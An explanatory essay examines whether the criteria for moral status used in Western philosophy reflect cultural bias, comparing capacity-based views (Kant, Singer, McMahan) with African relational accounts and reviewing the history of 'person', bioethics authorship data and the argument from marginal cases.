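# Western bias in the criteria for moral status

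## What moral status is and what the charge of bias claims

A being has moral status if others can wrong it. People then have duties to treat it in certain ways for its own sake, and not just because somebody else cares about it. Philosophers writing in English have mostly tried to explain moral status by some feature of the being itself, such as the ability to reason, self-awareness or the capacity to suffer. Critics, many of them working on African philosophy, object that this approach is Western, and that other traditions tie moral status to kinship, community or a shared way of life. Arguments about abortion, the care of people with severe cognitive impairments, the treatment of animals and the protection of ecosystems often rest on a view about which beings have moral status and how much of it they have.

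### Duties to a being and duties about it

Suppose someone is about to kick a dog. Most people think the dog's pain gives her a reason to stop, and that the reason would hold even if the dog had no owner and nobody ever found out. Her duty is a direct one: she owes it to the dog. Now suppose she is about to burst a neighbour's football. She shouldn't do that either, but nobody can wrong a football. She owes this duty to the neighbour, and it merely concerns the ball, which makes it an indirect duty. The football is a standard example, and Metz (2011), in *An African Theory of Moral Status*, uses it to define the concept: a being has moral status if it can be the object of a direct duty. (Thaddeus Metz is a philosopher based in South Africa, and much of the recent debate responds to his work.)

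People can agree on how to treat a being and still disagree about whether they owe it that treatment for its own sake. Kant argued against cruelty to animals because it might breed habits that lead people to mistreat other humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Grounds of Moral Status* points out that such a reason is not for the animal's sake. So someone could oppose kicking dogs as firmly as anyone else and still deny that dogs have moral status.

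The strength of a duty is also an unreliable guide to moral status. It may be worse for a parent to kill her own child than to kill a stranger's, but it doesn't follow that the two children differ in moral status. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the reasons that make up moral status are impartial, so they apply to every agent who could act on them, including an intelligent Martian. The parent has those reasons plus a further one from being the parent. Anyone who wants to ground moral status in relationships therefore has to explain how it differs from the special obligations that relationships also produce, since the two are easy to confuse.

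Many philosophers think moral status comes in degrees. Metz asks the reader to imagine driving a bus that must hit either a mouse or an adult human. Nearly everyone would hit the mouse, and he thinks the best explanation is that the mouse has moral status, but less than the human. Philosophers call the highest degree full moral status and usually ascribe it to ordinary adult humans. Its central element is a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or otherwise interfering with it, even to benefit several others. Some writers add strong reasons to help the being and to treat it fairly. Partial moral status could then mean weaker reasons of the same types, or fewer types of reason. For example, people might have a duty not to cause a chicken pain but no duty not to kill it.

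Not everyone accepts that moral status comes in degrees. Kant recognised only one moral status, which a being either has or lacks. Those who do accept degrees disagree about what happens when a being has more of whatever feature confers status. On a threshold view, every being that reaches the required level has the same status, however far it exceeds that level. On a scalar view, more of the feature means more status. The scalar view avoids a sharp and possibly arbitrary line, but if intelligence were the relevant feature, it would imply that cleverer people have a stronger right not to be killed, which hardly anyone believes.

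Moral agents can act rightly or wrongly, and moral patients are beings that others can wrong. An ordinary adult is both, while a newborn is only a patient. The philosopher Caesar Atuire gives companies as an example of agents that are not patients. People judge companies as agents when they praise or boycott them for how they pay their workers or treat the environment, but anyone who harms a company ultimately harms its owners, its employees or others with a stake in it. Atuire (2022), in *African perspectives of moral status*, uses "subject moral status" for the moral quality of what a being does and "object moral status" for its claim on others. He reserves "full moral status" for beings that have both this claim and a good record as agents. In the usual sense, full moral status concerns only what others owe a being, regardless of how well it behaves.

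### Individualism, holism and relationalism

Philosophers disagree most about what gives a being its moral status. Some of the features they propose are intrinsic properties, such as the capacity to feel pain, which a being has without essential reference to anything else. Others are relational properties, such as being someone's child, which a being has only through an actual or possible connection with another being. A few are hard to classify. Caring about someone seems to need a second party, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry classes the capacity to care as non-relational because the carer doesn't need any response from the other.

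Metz sorts theories of moral status into three families. Individualism is the view that moral status rests on a being's intrinsic properties, as in the theory that any being capable of pleasure or pain has moral status because of that capacity. Holism is the view that the bearers of moral status are groups. Metz's clearest example is the land ethic of the American conservationist Aldo Leopold. Theories that give standing to a species, over and above its members, are also holist.

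Relationalism is the view that moral status rests on relational properties. Metz's main Western example is the American philosopher Nel Noddings's early ethic of care, in which a being has moral status only to the extent that it responds to another's care, or would respond if someone offered it. He thinks this excludes far too many beings, including starving strangers in distant countries whom one could easily save. His own relational theory bases moral status instead on the capacity for a communal relationship.

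Metz uses the example of elephants to distinguish holism from relationalism, which can seem like the same idea because a group seems to be a set of related things. The elephants of Kenya and the elephants of India form a group, a species as he describes it, but the two populations never interact, so they have no relationship. A tourist riding an elephant has a relationship with it, though the two don't form a group. An ecosystem is both, since it is a group held together by interactions. But being a group and being in a relationship are different properties, and a theory of moral status has to choose which one it appeals to.

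Of the three families, individualists and relationalists agree that individual beings have moral status but disagree about why, whereas holists disagree with both about what has it. Many people would say that a human being has full moral status simply because she is human, a view that is hard to place in this scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats species membership as a relation in which an individual stands. By Metz's standard it doesn't seem to be one, because members of the same species can live and die without ever interacting.

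"Individualism" can also mean the social ideal of a self-reliant person who pursues her own goals and asks little of her neighbours. That ideal is logically separate from individualism about moral status. Someone who believes that the capacity to suffer is the whole basis of moral status can conclude that she must give most of her income to strangers and live communally, while someone who believes that human beings have moral status because they all descend from one family can also think it kindest for relatives to leave each other alone.

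Andanda and Düwell (2024), in *Individualistic Versus Relational Ethics*, make a related point about theories of right action. They argue that an ethics of rights need not describe isolated people defending their private projects, because people who recognise one another as holders of rights form a community, and some of those rights are claims to help. They were criticising Metz, who replies in *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory* (2025) that he uses "individualism" and "relationalism" for the values that mainly justify a theory's claims, and not necessarily for the culture the theory came from. He also does not think that every African philosopher is a relationalist. In his 2011 article, he cites Bénézet Bujo as an African individualist because Bujo seems to base moral status on a being's spiritual nature.

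### Two senses of "person"

English-language ethics usually treats personhood as a status, so that calling a being a person means it has the highest moral standing. In *Authors meet critics* (2025), a summary of their book on African and Western ideas of the person, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and Atuire describe the dominant Western view as holding that persons have the source of their exceptional worth "inside themselves", in capacities such as consciousness, reason or language.

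Much African philosophy instead uses the word "person" for a human being who has grown into a morally good member of a community. Personhood in this sense comes in degrees, and people can fail to achieve it or lose it. The Akan, a people of Ghana and Ivory Coast, use the word *onipa* both for any member of the human species and for someone who has achieved personhood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person*, the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu took the two meanings to mark a real conceptual difference, since people can differ in how much of a person they are but not in how human they are.

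A bioethicist who says "a newborn is not yet a person" may well mean that killing a newborn wrongs her less than killing an adult wrongs the adult, or doesn't wrong her at all. Someone speaking of achievement may mean only that the child has not had time to become good, which implies nothing about how others may treat her. Atuire argues that people have, if anything, a greater obligation to help infants, because infants are not at fault for being unable to act as moral agents yet. Similarly, he writes that the Akan may say a deplorable man is not a person, but are quick to add that others must still treat him humanely. *Personhood and Moral Recognition in African Moral Thought* also separates achievement from moral status. It treats virtue as the goal of a human life, and dignity, or moral status, as a distinct part of the same ethics.

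Writers sometimes slide from one sense to the other, and the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti may do so in a well-known passage. He contrasts Western views, which define the person by some feature of the lone individual, with an African view on which the community defines the person, "not some isolated static quality of rationality, will, or memory". Metz reads Menkiti as speaking mainly about moral excellence. But Metz observes that rationality, will and memory are classic Western candidates for the basis of moral status, and that hardly anyone in the West has offered them as an account of virtue. He therefore thinks that Menkiti is slipping into the subject of moral status here.

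Whether Metz is right determines whether Menkiti disagrees with the Western philosophers he criticises. If Menkiti is describing how people become good, he and those philosophers are answering different questions, and both could be correct. If he means that belonging to a community is what gives a being moral status, they do disagree, and he would have to explain why it is still possible to wrong a hermit or a prisoner in solitary confinement.

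### Neglect, origin and error

Critics who say that the usual criteria for moral status show a Western bias may be making any of three claims, and they often make all three.

One claim is that the debate ignores non-Western thought. In *Jecker and Atuire's African reflections on being a person*, Metz says that mainstream discussion still neglects East Asian, South American and African work. He mentions two major encyclopedia entries, including *The Grounds of Moral Status*, that cite no non-Western view.

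The charge of bias can also be a claim about origin, that the usual criteria come from one tradition. Jecker and Atuire make this claim when they describe mainstream views of the person as tied to the particular culture, economy and history of the contemporary West.

The boldest form of the charge is that the criteria are wrong or incomplete because of where they come from. According to Metz, Jecker and Atuire argue in their book that Western theories have failed for hundreds of years to explain the long-standing conviction that all human beings have full and equal moral status from birth to death, but ideas from sub-Saharan Africa can explain it.

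Showing that non-Western thinkers have been neglected doesn't show that a criterion is Western in origin. Suppose that thinkers in several parts of the world had each settled on the capacity to suffer without any contact with Europe. An English-language handbook might leave them out, but the criterion in it would not be specifically Western. Nor does a criterion's origin show that it is mistaken, since an idea that arose in only one place may still be true. Metz accepts this about his own theory. He calls it African because it draws on ideas that are especially prominent in sub-Saharan thought, but says the label matters little compared with how well the theory fits people's firmest judgements about which beings have moral status.

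A critic who makes the claim of error has to show both that the criteria fail and that their Western origin is to blame. Western philosophers have argued for decades that each other's criteria fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the exclusion of infants as a stock objection to theories based on sophisticated cognitive capacities, and it concludes that no existing theory fully explains why infants and people with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status while most animals do not. Someone could accept both points without thinking that the criteria's Western origin had anything to do with these failures.

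In their book *What is a person*, Jecker and Atuire argue that Jewish and Christian thinkers had a reason to hold that all human beings, and only human beings, are persons, because they believed that God made humans alone in his image. Secular philosophers who want to keep that conclusion have given up the belief that supported it, and Jecker and Atuire see no obvious replacement.

Each claim needs different evidence. One can test the claim of neglect by looking at what the handbooks and journals cite. The claim about origin requires studying the history of Western philosophy and of the traditions that critics set against it. The claim of error is harder to establish because it requires moral argument about particular beings, and people on each side bring their own convictions about those beings.

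## The case that the usual criteria are a Western inheritance

Philosophers who ground moral status in reason or self-awareness usually present these criteria as conclusions anyone could reach by thinking carefully. The critics' best reply is that the criteria came out of a long dispute in Christian Europe over the word "person", and that secular philosophers kept some of its results after giving up the beliefs behind them. Someone with a different history might not find it obvious that a being's worth lies in its mind.

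### From mask to mind

The Latin *persona* meant the mask an actor wore, and then the part someone plays, on stage or in life. Parts involve other people, since nobody can be a father without a child or a magistrate without citizens. This is one reason Jecker and Atuire think early Greek and Roman views of the person had much in common with African ones. They trace the later split to the centuries between the early Church Fathers and the Middle Ages, when Christianity became dominant in the West.

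Christian theologians needed the word "person" for problems such as how Christ could be one person with both a divine and a human nature. Early in the sixth century the Roman philosopher Boethius, writing on that question, defined a person as an individual substance of a rational nature. He knew that the word came from the theatre, but his definition left out the role and the audience and kept only the idea that a person is somebody in particular. God, the angels and all human beings are persons under this definition. A newborn qualifies as fully as an adult, because the definition depends on the kind of nature someone has and not on how well they can use it.

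Boethius's definition separates persons from stones and horses without explaining why persons matter more. Jews and Christians already had an explanation in the doctrine that God made human beings in his own image. On this view, people have worth whatever they achieve and whatever their neighbours think of them, but that worth lies partly in their relation to God, since an image is always an image of something else.

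John Locke separated the person from the human animal in a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He defined a person as a thinking being that can reason, reflect and consider itself as the same thing at different times and places. He kept Boethius's requirement of rationality but replaced substance with consciousness, so his definition no longer guaranteed that every human being is a person. An infant who can't yet think about herself doesn't meet it. But Locke called "person" a forensic term, and he wanted to know when the person facing punishment is the same one who committed the crime, not how to treat infants.

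Kant made the definition a test of moral worth. In passages quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*, he holds that rational beings are persons because their nature marks them out as ends in themselves, while beings without reason are things and have value only as means. He also says that being able to think "I" raises a human being infinitely above every other creature on earth. Kant combined Boethius's criterion of reason with Locke's criterion of self-consciousness and gave them the exalted worth that Christians had explained by saying that humans were made in God's image, but he held that reason itself confers this worth.

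Scholars disagree about whether Kant also left infants out. Allen Wood reads him as denying that beings with only potential reason are persons, though Wood himself thinks respect for rational nature extends to them. Christine Korsgaard counts even fetuses as persons because they belong to a kind of being that can reason, a criterion close to Boethius's.

In 1972 the philosopher Michael Tooley proposed that a being has a right to life only if it is aware of itself as a continuing subject of mental states. This criterion is much like Locke's, and it excludes newborns. Peter Singer gives equal weight to the equal interests of every being that can suffer, but allows that self-conscious beings, who can plan for their own future, may have rights that merely conscious ones lack. He has written that a calf, a pig or a chicken ranks well above a human fetus at any stage of pregnancy. Both men rejected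 the belief that all human beings, and only human beings, have the highest status, but they still based that status on the individual's mind.

### A conclusion that lost its premise

This history strengthens Jecker and Atuire's argument that secular philosophers kept the idea that all human beings have equal inner worth after giving up the idea that God made them in his image. Neither reason nor self-awareness can replace the image of God as the basis for that equal worth, since some people have little of either.

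*What is a person* includes one attempt to fill the gap, by the Catholic writer John Noonan. He proposed that the human genetic code gives human beings their exclusive status, which would provide a secular reason for the old conclusion. Opponents called this speciesism, a term Richard Ryder coined in the 1970s for a prejudice he thought similar to racism. They believe that species membership is morally arbitrary, which would make human genes no better a reason for special treatment than skin colour.

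This is a serious problem for anyone who wants both a capacity-based criterion and the equality of all human beings. It is much less of a problem for Tooley and Singer, who saw that the criterion no longer supported this equality and stopped defending it. To show that they were wrong, a critic has to argue that newborns have full moral status, and the history of the word "person" can't establish that. Kantians have also defended the idea of inner worth rather than simply keeping it out of habit. Korsgaard argues, without relying on God, that anyone who values anything must presuppose the value of their own capacity to reason, though her argument may fail.

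The capacity to suffer fits the history less well. In the 1780s Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. He was rejecting the criterion that runs from Boethius to Kant. Jecker and Chung, in *Lessons from li* (2025), nevertheless group his view with Kant's as an appeal to sophisticated cognitive capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the grounds of moral status more accurately classifies sentience as a rudimentary capacity, which most animals have. A critic can still say that Bentham, like Kant, based his answer on the individual's own capacities, but this is a much weaker connection than a shared definition of the person.

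Some bioethicists want to stop using the word "personhood" altogether. In "The End of Personhood" (2024), Blumenthal-Barby argues that the word cuts debate short by sorting beings into those with serious rights and those without, and that it shields speciesism from criticism. She also argues that it is insulting to the people it excludes and too blunt for new cases such as human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Critics of the Western account reply that these are faults of one conception of personhood. Many African thinkers treat personhood as a matter of degree, tie it to relationships and extend it to animals or ecosystems, so these critics think bioethicists should look beyond Western accounts before they abandon the concept.

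The reply answers some of these complaints better than others. A view that grounds status in relationships can include a person with severe cognitive impairments whom a test of reasoning would exclude, and Blumenthal-Barby accepts this about the relational theories of two American philosophers, Hilde Lindemann and Eva Kittay. The point about degrees is weaker, because the degrees are usually of moral excellence. How good someone has become doesn't determine whether they have serious rights, which was Blumenthal-Barby's question.

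### Who takes part in the debate

Metz's complaint about the two Stanford Encyclopedia entries still held in July 2026. The entry on the grounds of moral status, by Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum, contained no non-Western view in its text or bibliography. Lori Gruen and Susana Monsó, who wrote the entry on animals, cite Frantz Fanon and others on how racism has shaped the category of the human, but they discuss no African, Asian or Indigenous account of what gives a being moral status. Inuit hunters appear in their entry in a puzzle about whether a starving family may kill and eat an explorer, but the puzzle is about how a utilitarian should weigh the family's interests and doesn't include Inuit views on the moral status of animals or people.

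Both entries discuss relationships. Gruen and Monsó quote the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who denies that moral considerability is an intrinsic property of any creature, and Jaworska and Tannenbaum discuss several theories that appeal to special relationships. Their main objection to these theories is that relationships don't produce impartial reasons, but they make impartiality part of the concept of moral status before they compare any theories. A critic could fairly ask whether people in other traditions would accept the concept in that form.

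They also test theories against what they call the commonsense view, on which infants and people with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status and most animals don't. They attribute this view to non-philosophers in general. They acknowledge that cultures disagree, but cite no evidence of what people in any particular culture believe.

Jecker and Chung cite two counts of who publishes in bioethics, a neighbouring field where much of the argument about persons takes place, but they misreport one of them. In their article, they attribute 84.5% of highly cited papers to the United States and 65.3% to the United Kingdom or Canada, which adds up to about 150%. Jin and Hakkarinen (2017) found in *Highlights in bioethics through 40 years* that the three countries together produced 84.5% of the papers and the United States alone 65.3%, which leaves about 19% for the other two. Jecker and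 Chung give the combined figure correctly in *Confucian-inspired global bioethics*, a blog post about their article.

Jin and Hakkarinen studied the 20 most cited bioethics articles from each year between 1975 and 2014, 800 in all. Almost half were about clinical ethics, so many probably have little to do with moral status. The share from countries other than these three grew in the later years, and Jin and Hakkarinen concluded that the field was becoming more international.

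The other count is older but more detailed. In *How international is bioethics?*, Borry, Schotsmans and Dierickx (2006) examined 4,029 articles published in nine journals between 1990 and 2003 and assigned each to the country of its first author's institution.

| Origin of the articles | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,390 | 59.3% |
| United Kingdom | 544 | 13.5% |
| Canada | 160 | 4.0% |
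| Australia | 154 | 3.8% |
| All low- and middle-income countries | 156 | 3.9% |

The American share fell from 67.5% in the first half of the period to 52.7% in the second, mostly because Western Europeans were publishing more. Borry and colleagues found no significant rise in the share from poorer countries.

These figures show a bias towards the English-speaking world more clearly than one towards the West. Institutions in China produced 24 of the articles, and institutions in France only 13. The count leaves out journals in other languages, so it is nearly as likely to miss a French philosopher who writes in French about Kant's idea of dignity as a Chinese philosopher who writes in Chinese about Confucius. It also omits some important English-language journals, including *Developing World Bioethics*. An author's institution doesn't show which view she holds, either. Jecker and Atuire themselves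 work at universities in the United States, Britain and elsewhere, and would add to the Western total whenever they published from Seattle or Oxford.

Jecker and Chung give better evidence about the content of the field when they describe an exchange over the four principles of the American bioethicists James Childress and Tom Beauchamp: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Childress and Beauchamp regard these as norms that everyone committed to morality shares. Scholars in Hong Kong objected that Confucian ethics includes duties of children to care for their parents, which governments should support. Childress and Beauchamp answered that such duties fit comfortably within their principles. Jecker and Chung suspect that this reply tests Confucian ethics against the four principles without testing the principles against Confucian ethics.

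### WEIRD psychology, Chinese nurses and human rights

Joseph Henrich and his colleagues use the acronym WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They argue that psychologists have drawn conclusions about humans in general from studies of these people, who are unusual in many ways. In the passages that Jecker and Chung quote, Henrich describes WEIRD people as individualistic and analytical. He says they think more about their own attributes and accomplishments than about their relationships and social roles, look for universal categories and rules, and show less favouritism than others do towards family and friends.

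Critics understandably find this suggestive, because it invites a conjecture about why some philosophers find a theory attractive. People who already think of themselves as bundles of attributes may find it natural that an attribute gives a being its moral status, and people who prize impartial rules may find it natural that moral status has to be impartial. But Henrich's description concerns the average psychology of populations, and it contains no finding about which beings people in different societies think they can wrong. It also fits some philosophers poorly, such as Singer, whose views about animals and newborns are far from what most of his neighbours believe.

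The hypothesis is a bigger problem for appeals to common sense. If philosophers test theories of moral status against what "we" intuitively believe, and "we" are mostly WEIRD, they can't assume that the rest of humanity shares those intuitions. Finding out whether it does would take surveys in many societies.

Jecker and Chung find a similar contrast in a 1984 paper by the American medical sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, who had observed medical work in mainland China. Fox and Swazey thought American bioethics was too narrow and too centred on North America. The "medical morality" they found in China began from a person's statuses and roles and the duties that came with them. Nurses learned to put patients' interests first and to treat patients as sisters and brothers, whereas American bioethicists gave more weight to the patient's right to decide for herself.

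As Jecker and Chung acknowledge, instructions to nurses don't show how nurses behave or what they believe. It is also unclear how much of this morality was Confucian, since the instruction to serve the patient "wholeheartedly" closely resembles the Chinese Communist Party's slogan about serving the people. The contrast was not always so sharp either, because Western medical morality was once a gentleman's code of virtue. Most importantly, Fox and Swazey were comparing ideas about how medical workers should act. A nurse could treat every patient as a sister and still think patients matter because they can suffer.

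Henry Rosemont, an American scholar of Confucian thought, argues that the idea of human rights assumes people are freely choosing, autonomous individuals. He traces this view through Descartes and Locke to the American and French declarations of the eighteenth century. In his view, those who present such rights as a standard for all nations are promoting the outlook of the Western industrial democracies. Jecker and Chung apply his argument to UNESCO's declaration on bioethics and human rights, which gives the individual's interests priority over the sole interest of science or society and doesn't let a community leader consent on someone's behalf. They see the same outlook in the World Health Organization's 2022 guidelines on abortion care, where the ethical discussion is entirely about individual rights.

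Rosemont's genealogy explains where the language of rights came from better than it explains who has moral status. Declarations of human rights cover infants and people in comas, who aren't making free choices. If autonomy were the basis of those rights, the declarations would protect far fewer people than they do. Jecker and Atuire could take this as another case in which people kept a universal conclusion after giving up the belief that supported it. A defender of human rights could equally take it as a sign that the rights never depended on autonomy.

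### How far the evidence reaches

Of the three claims in the charge of bias, the claim of neglect has the most support. Both encyclopedia entries leave out non-Western accounts of moral status. The authorship counts fit this pattern, though they cover English-language bioethics and the newer count ends in 2014.

The evidence partly supports the claim about origin. English-speaking philosophers did inherit their talk of persons, reason and self-awareness roughly as the critics describe. Whether other traditions arrived at similar criteria on their own is a separate question. The history is also less purely Christian than Jecker and Atuire's dates suggest, because Boethius took his idea of a rational nature from Greek philosophy.

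None of this evidence shows that the criteria are wrong. The argument about the image of God comes closest, but it shows only that the belief in human equality has lost one of its justifications. That belief could still be true, and so could the view that moral status depends on what a being can think or feel.

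## The case for judging each being by its own capacities

People whose idea of a person was shaped by Boethius and Locke can still ask whether that idea is right. Defenders of capacity-based criteria argue for them without appealing to God or any tradition. Kantians start from a being's ability to choose and utilitarians from its ability to suffer, so they protect very different sets of beings.

### Choosing and dignity

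Kant's criterion is autonomy, the capacity to set goals by reasoning about what to do. A hungry dog goes after food, but a hungry person can ask whether to eat, leave the food for her children or go on hunger strike, and then act on her answer. Kant thought this capacity gave every rational being a dignity, so that others must not use that being merely as a means to their own ends.

In rough outline, Korsgaard argues that the ability to choose gives each person a claim on others. Someone who decides to learn the piano treats it as worth pursuing, and Korsgaard thinks it is worth pursuing because she has rationally chosen it. She must therefore regard her own capacity for rational choice as a source of value, and as valuable in itself. Other people have the same capacity, so she can't consistently value it in herself and treat it as worthless in them.

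Both halves of this argument are open to question. The pianist may think that music is worth playing whether or not she chooses it, so her choice didn't create the value. She may also value her capacity to choose because it is hers, as she values her own comfort, and see no reason to value that capacity in anyone else. Kantians have replies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the grounds of moral status cites both critics and defenders.

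Contractualists reach a similar criterion by deriving morality from an agreement that rational agents would make under suitable conditions. Anyone who can join such an agreement can demand protection and promise it in return, which explains why they have full moral status. Contractualists find it harder to explain the status of anyone who can't take part. Some answer that parents would refuse any agreement that left their children unprotected, but it is unclear whether that would give people reasons to protect the children for the children's own sake.

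An attraction of Kant's view is that a rational being's worth doesn't depend on what others want. *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) contrasts rational beings with things such as paintings and teddy bears, which lose their protection when the last person who cared about them stops caring. Kant called such things relative ends and rational beings objective ends, so a man whom nobody loves or needs has the same dignity as anyone else. However, Kant also classed animals as relative ends, a result the sentience criterion avoids.

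### Suffering and interests

Singer's case for weighing equal interests equally starts from the idea that ethics requires people to consider the interests of everyone their actions affect. A being that can feel pain has at least an interest in not feeling it. A stone has no interests, because nothing anyone does to it can make things better or worse from its point of view. Singer picks out sentience, and not wings or a good memory, because he thinks a being without sentience has no interests to consider.

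Some environmental philosophers object that trees and ecosystems also have interests, since they can thrive or decline. But the entry on the grounds of moral status observes that these writers don't explain why such wider interests should matter morally. Singer can point to what pain is like for an animal, and a tree in a drought has no obvious equivalent. Concern for sentient beings is also not unique to utilitarians, since it has its own long history in Indian thought.

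Equal consideration doesn't require identical treatment. Singer writes in *All Animals Are Equal* that since a pig can't vote, it makes no sense to talk of its right to vote. The same reasoning applies to killing. A woman with plans for the next thirty years usually loses more by dying than a rabbit does. Someone who can pull only one of them from a fire therefore has a stronger reason to save the woman, even if she and the rabbit have the same moral status.

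### Moral individualism

The American philosopher James Rachels gave the name "moral individualism" to the view that how others may treat an individual depends on that individual's own characteristics, not on the groups it belongs to. Singer and many other defenders of capacity-based criteria share this view. Rachels combined it with a principle of equality, under which people should treat two individuals alike unless a relevant difference between them justifies treating them differently. In *Why Darwinians Should Support Equal Treatment for Other Great Apes* he credits Aristotle with the rule that like cases call for like treatment. Which differences are relevant depends on the treatment. A pig's inability to follow an election justifies denying it a vote, but has no bearing on whether someone may burn the pig.

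Rachels's principle is broader than individualism about moral status. Monsó and Grimm (2019), in *An Alternative to the Orthodoxy in Animal Ethics?*, point out that relationships are also characteristics of individuals. Being somebody's daughter is a fact about a particular girl, so a theory that gave her moral status for that reason could still satisfy his definition. They add that Rachels wanted to rule out appeals to species and can't have meant to rule out every appeal to groups, since a football coach who keeps outsiders off the pitch during training wrongs nobody.

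The philosopher Jeff McMahan defends a version of this view that relationalists clearly reject. In *Our Fellow Creatures* (2005), he accepts that relationships such as parenthood create special obligations, but he thinks the basic reasons not to kill or harm a being come from its intrinsic properties.

Moral individualism is meant to stop group membership, popularity or usefulness from determining what people may do to a being. In *Do Animals Have a Right to Liberty?* Rachels, like Ryder, compared species with race, and he assumed that neither is by itself a reason to treat a being worse. On that assumption, anyone who grants a right to humans but denies it to another animal has to find another difference that is relevant to the right.

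An animal's popularity often decides how people treat it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* gives the example of puppy mills, which cause public outrage. People who hear that conditions on factory farms are as bad or worse usually reply that the victims are "just animals". But dogs are animals too, and nothing about a pig's capacity to suffer explains the different reaction. A being's usefulness to people is an even worse guide, because those who profit from it have a motive to think it doesn't matter much.

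Defenders of moral individualism see it as protection for outsiders. A refugee may arrive in a country where she has no family and nobody shares her language or religion. She can still reason and suffer, and her claim on the people there doesn't depend on their accepting her as one of their own. Societies have often denied foreigners, women and racial minorities full moral status, and on a capacity-based view this was plainly a mistake. A racist who says that the people he despises can't reason is refuted by the evidence. But he may be right that they don't belong to his community, and then his opponent has to show that belonging shouldn't matter.

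The protection could extend beyond human beings. An intelligent alien would have full moral status by Kant's criterion, and McMahan thinks most people would recognise a high status in an animal that turned out to be self-conscious and autonomous. But the protection covers only outsiders who have the relevant capacity.

### The argument from marginal cases

Some human beings may have no greater mental capacities than some animals. Philosophers usually call the argument based on this the argument from marginal cases, though some prefer "species overlap", which doesn't describe disabled people as marginal.

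Imagine a dog and a girl who was born with a very severe cognitive impairment. Both feel pain, enjoy company and recognise a few familiar faces. Neither can reason about what to do or think about her own future, and neither will ever be able to. The dog has no owner and the girl has no surviving family, so killing either would not bereave anyone. Researchers could save several people by performing a lethal experiment on one of them. The argument then goes as follows:

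1. If it is permissible to do something to one being and wrong to do it to another, there must be a morally relevant difference between them.
2. Where no special relationship is involved, the only relevant differences lie in what each being can do or experience, or could come to do or experience.
3. The girl and the dog don't differ in these respects.
4. Therefore, if it is permissible to kill the dog for the experiment, it is permissible to kill the girl, and if it is wrong to kill the girl, it is wrong to kill the dog.

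Nearly everyone believes it would be wrong to kill the girl, and animal advocates infer that it would also be wrong to kill the dog. But a person could be just as consistent by accepting the killing of both. Rachels himself thought it a mistake to give more respect to the life of an infant with Tay-Sachs disease, who will die without ever having much of a mental life, than to the life of an intelligent chimpanzee. Critics such as Alice Crary find it repugnant that someone could meet the demand for consistency by treating disabled people worse.

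Existing practice does not treat beings with similar capacities alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, most people accept painful and even lethal research on primates if it promises enough for human health. Researchers may enrol a cognitively disabled person in potentially harmful studies only if she is likely to benefit, the risk is negligible and her legal representative consents. These rules apply even if she understands the research no better than a primate would.

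The third premise is open to doubt. The American philosopher Eva Kittay doubts that any human being has only the capacities of an animal. McMahan replies that the brain develops gradually, so it would be surprising if development never stopped between the level of an infant born without a higher brain and that of an ordinary person. He may well be right, but his argument doesn't show which people, if any, are at that point. Someone who can't speak may understand far more than tests reveal, which is a strong practical reason not to act on the comparison.

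Other philosophers reject the conclusion outright. Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas say they are more certain that all human beings are morally equal, and superior to other animals, than they could be of any argument against it. It is reasonable to reject a clever argument for an absurd conclusion this way, but people have felt equally certain of moral beliefs that were mere prejudice. Monsó and Grimm argue, more modestly, that the argument persuades people only because they already have firm practices concerning human beings. If a man says he may eat cows because they have no concept of death, reminding him that babies have none either may change how he sees the cow, but only because he would never think of eating a baby.

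### A dilemma and three repairs

Anyone who wants to protect the girl but not the dog has to name a relevant property that she has and the dog lacks. A demanding capacity such as self-government excludes her, along with newborns and some disabled adults, while an undemanding one such as sentience includes her but gives many animals the same status. *Darwinism and Human Dignity* (2007) reports that Rachels expected this difficulty because, if humans evolved from other animals, any capacity that might give humans a special dignity is probably present to some degree in other species.

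Many defenders of the sentience criterion gladly accept that animals have equal status. They can still say that killing an ordinary adult does more harm than killing a dog, because the adult has more to lose. But this doesn't distinguish the dog from the girl, who has the same interests at stake, or from an infant who will die of a disease before she learns to reason.

One repair appeals to potential. A healthy newborn can't reason yet but can develop the ability to, and perhaps this is enough for full moral status. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States has no right to command the armed forces. Potential can still matter. People offer scholarships to promising musicians, and children would have a complaint if adults never prepared them to vote. But early embryos also have the potential to reason, so the repair gives them full moral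 status too, which many people doubt they have. It also doesn't give the girl full moral status, because she has never had that potential.

Another repair appeals to the norm for a species. On one version, the girl has full moral status because she is human. But if there were Martians as intelligent as humans, and one of them had the same impairment as the girl, it would be arbitrary to protect her and not the Martian. Most defenders therefore say that a being has full status if normal members of its species can reason. However, belonging to a species depends on ancestry, genes or the ability to interbreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the grounds of moral status asks why membership should matter morally if a being can be a member without any of the features that make the species morally important.

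McMahan imagines "Superchimps" with enhanced minds. If they came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, the norm for the species would change. If moral status depended on that norm, ordinary chimpanzees would then rise in status although nothing about them had changed. He also describes a case in which being judged by the species norm makes someone worse off. Suppose that human beings are sinful by nature and deserve to go to hell, but God has inexplicably made one woman without sin. McMahan expects most people to think that a just God would judge her as she is and not as a typical human being.

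Some philosophers treat membership of the human species as something like a family tie, which gives human beings a special reason to look after one another. McMahan doubts that the resemblance is close enough to matter. Parents and children have a personal relationship, and members of a culture share values, but two members of a species may have only a biological connection, like two members of a race. He also thinks that loyalty to the species does more harm than good, because the animals that suffer from it far outnumber the disabled people who benefit.

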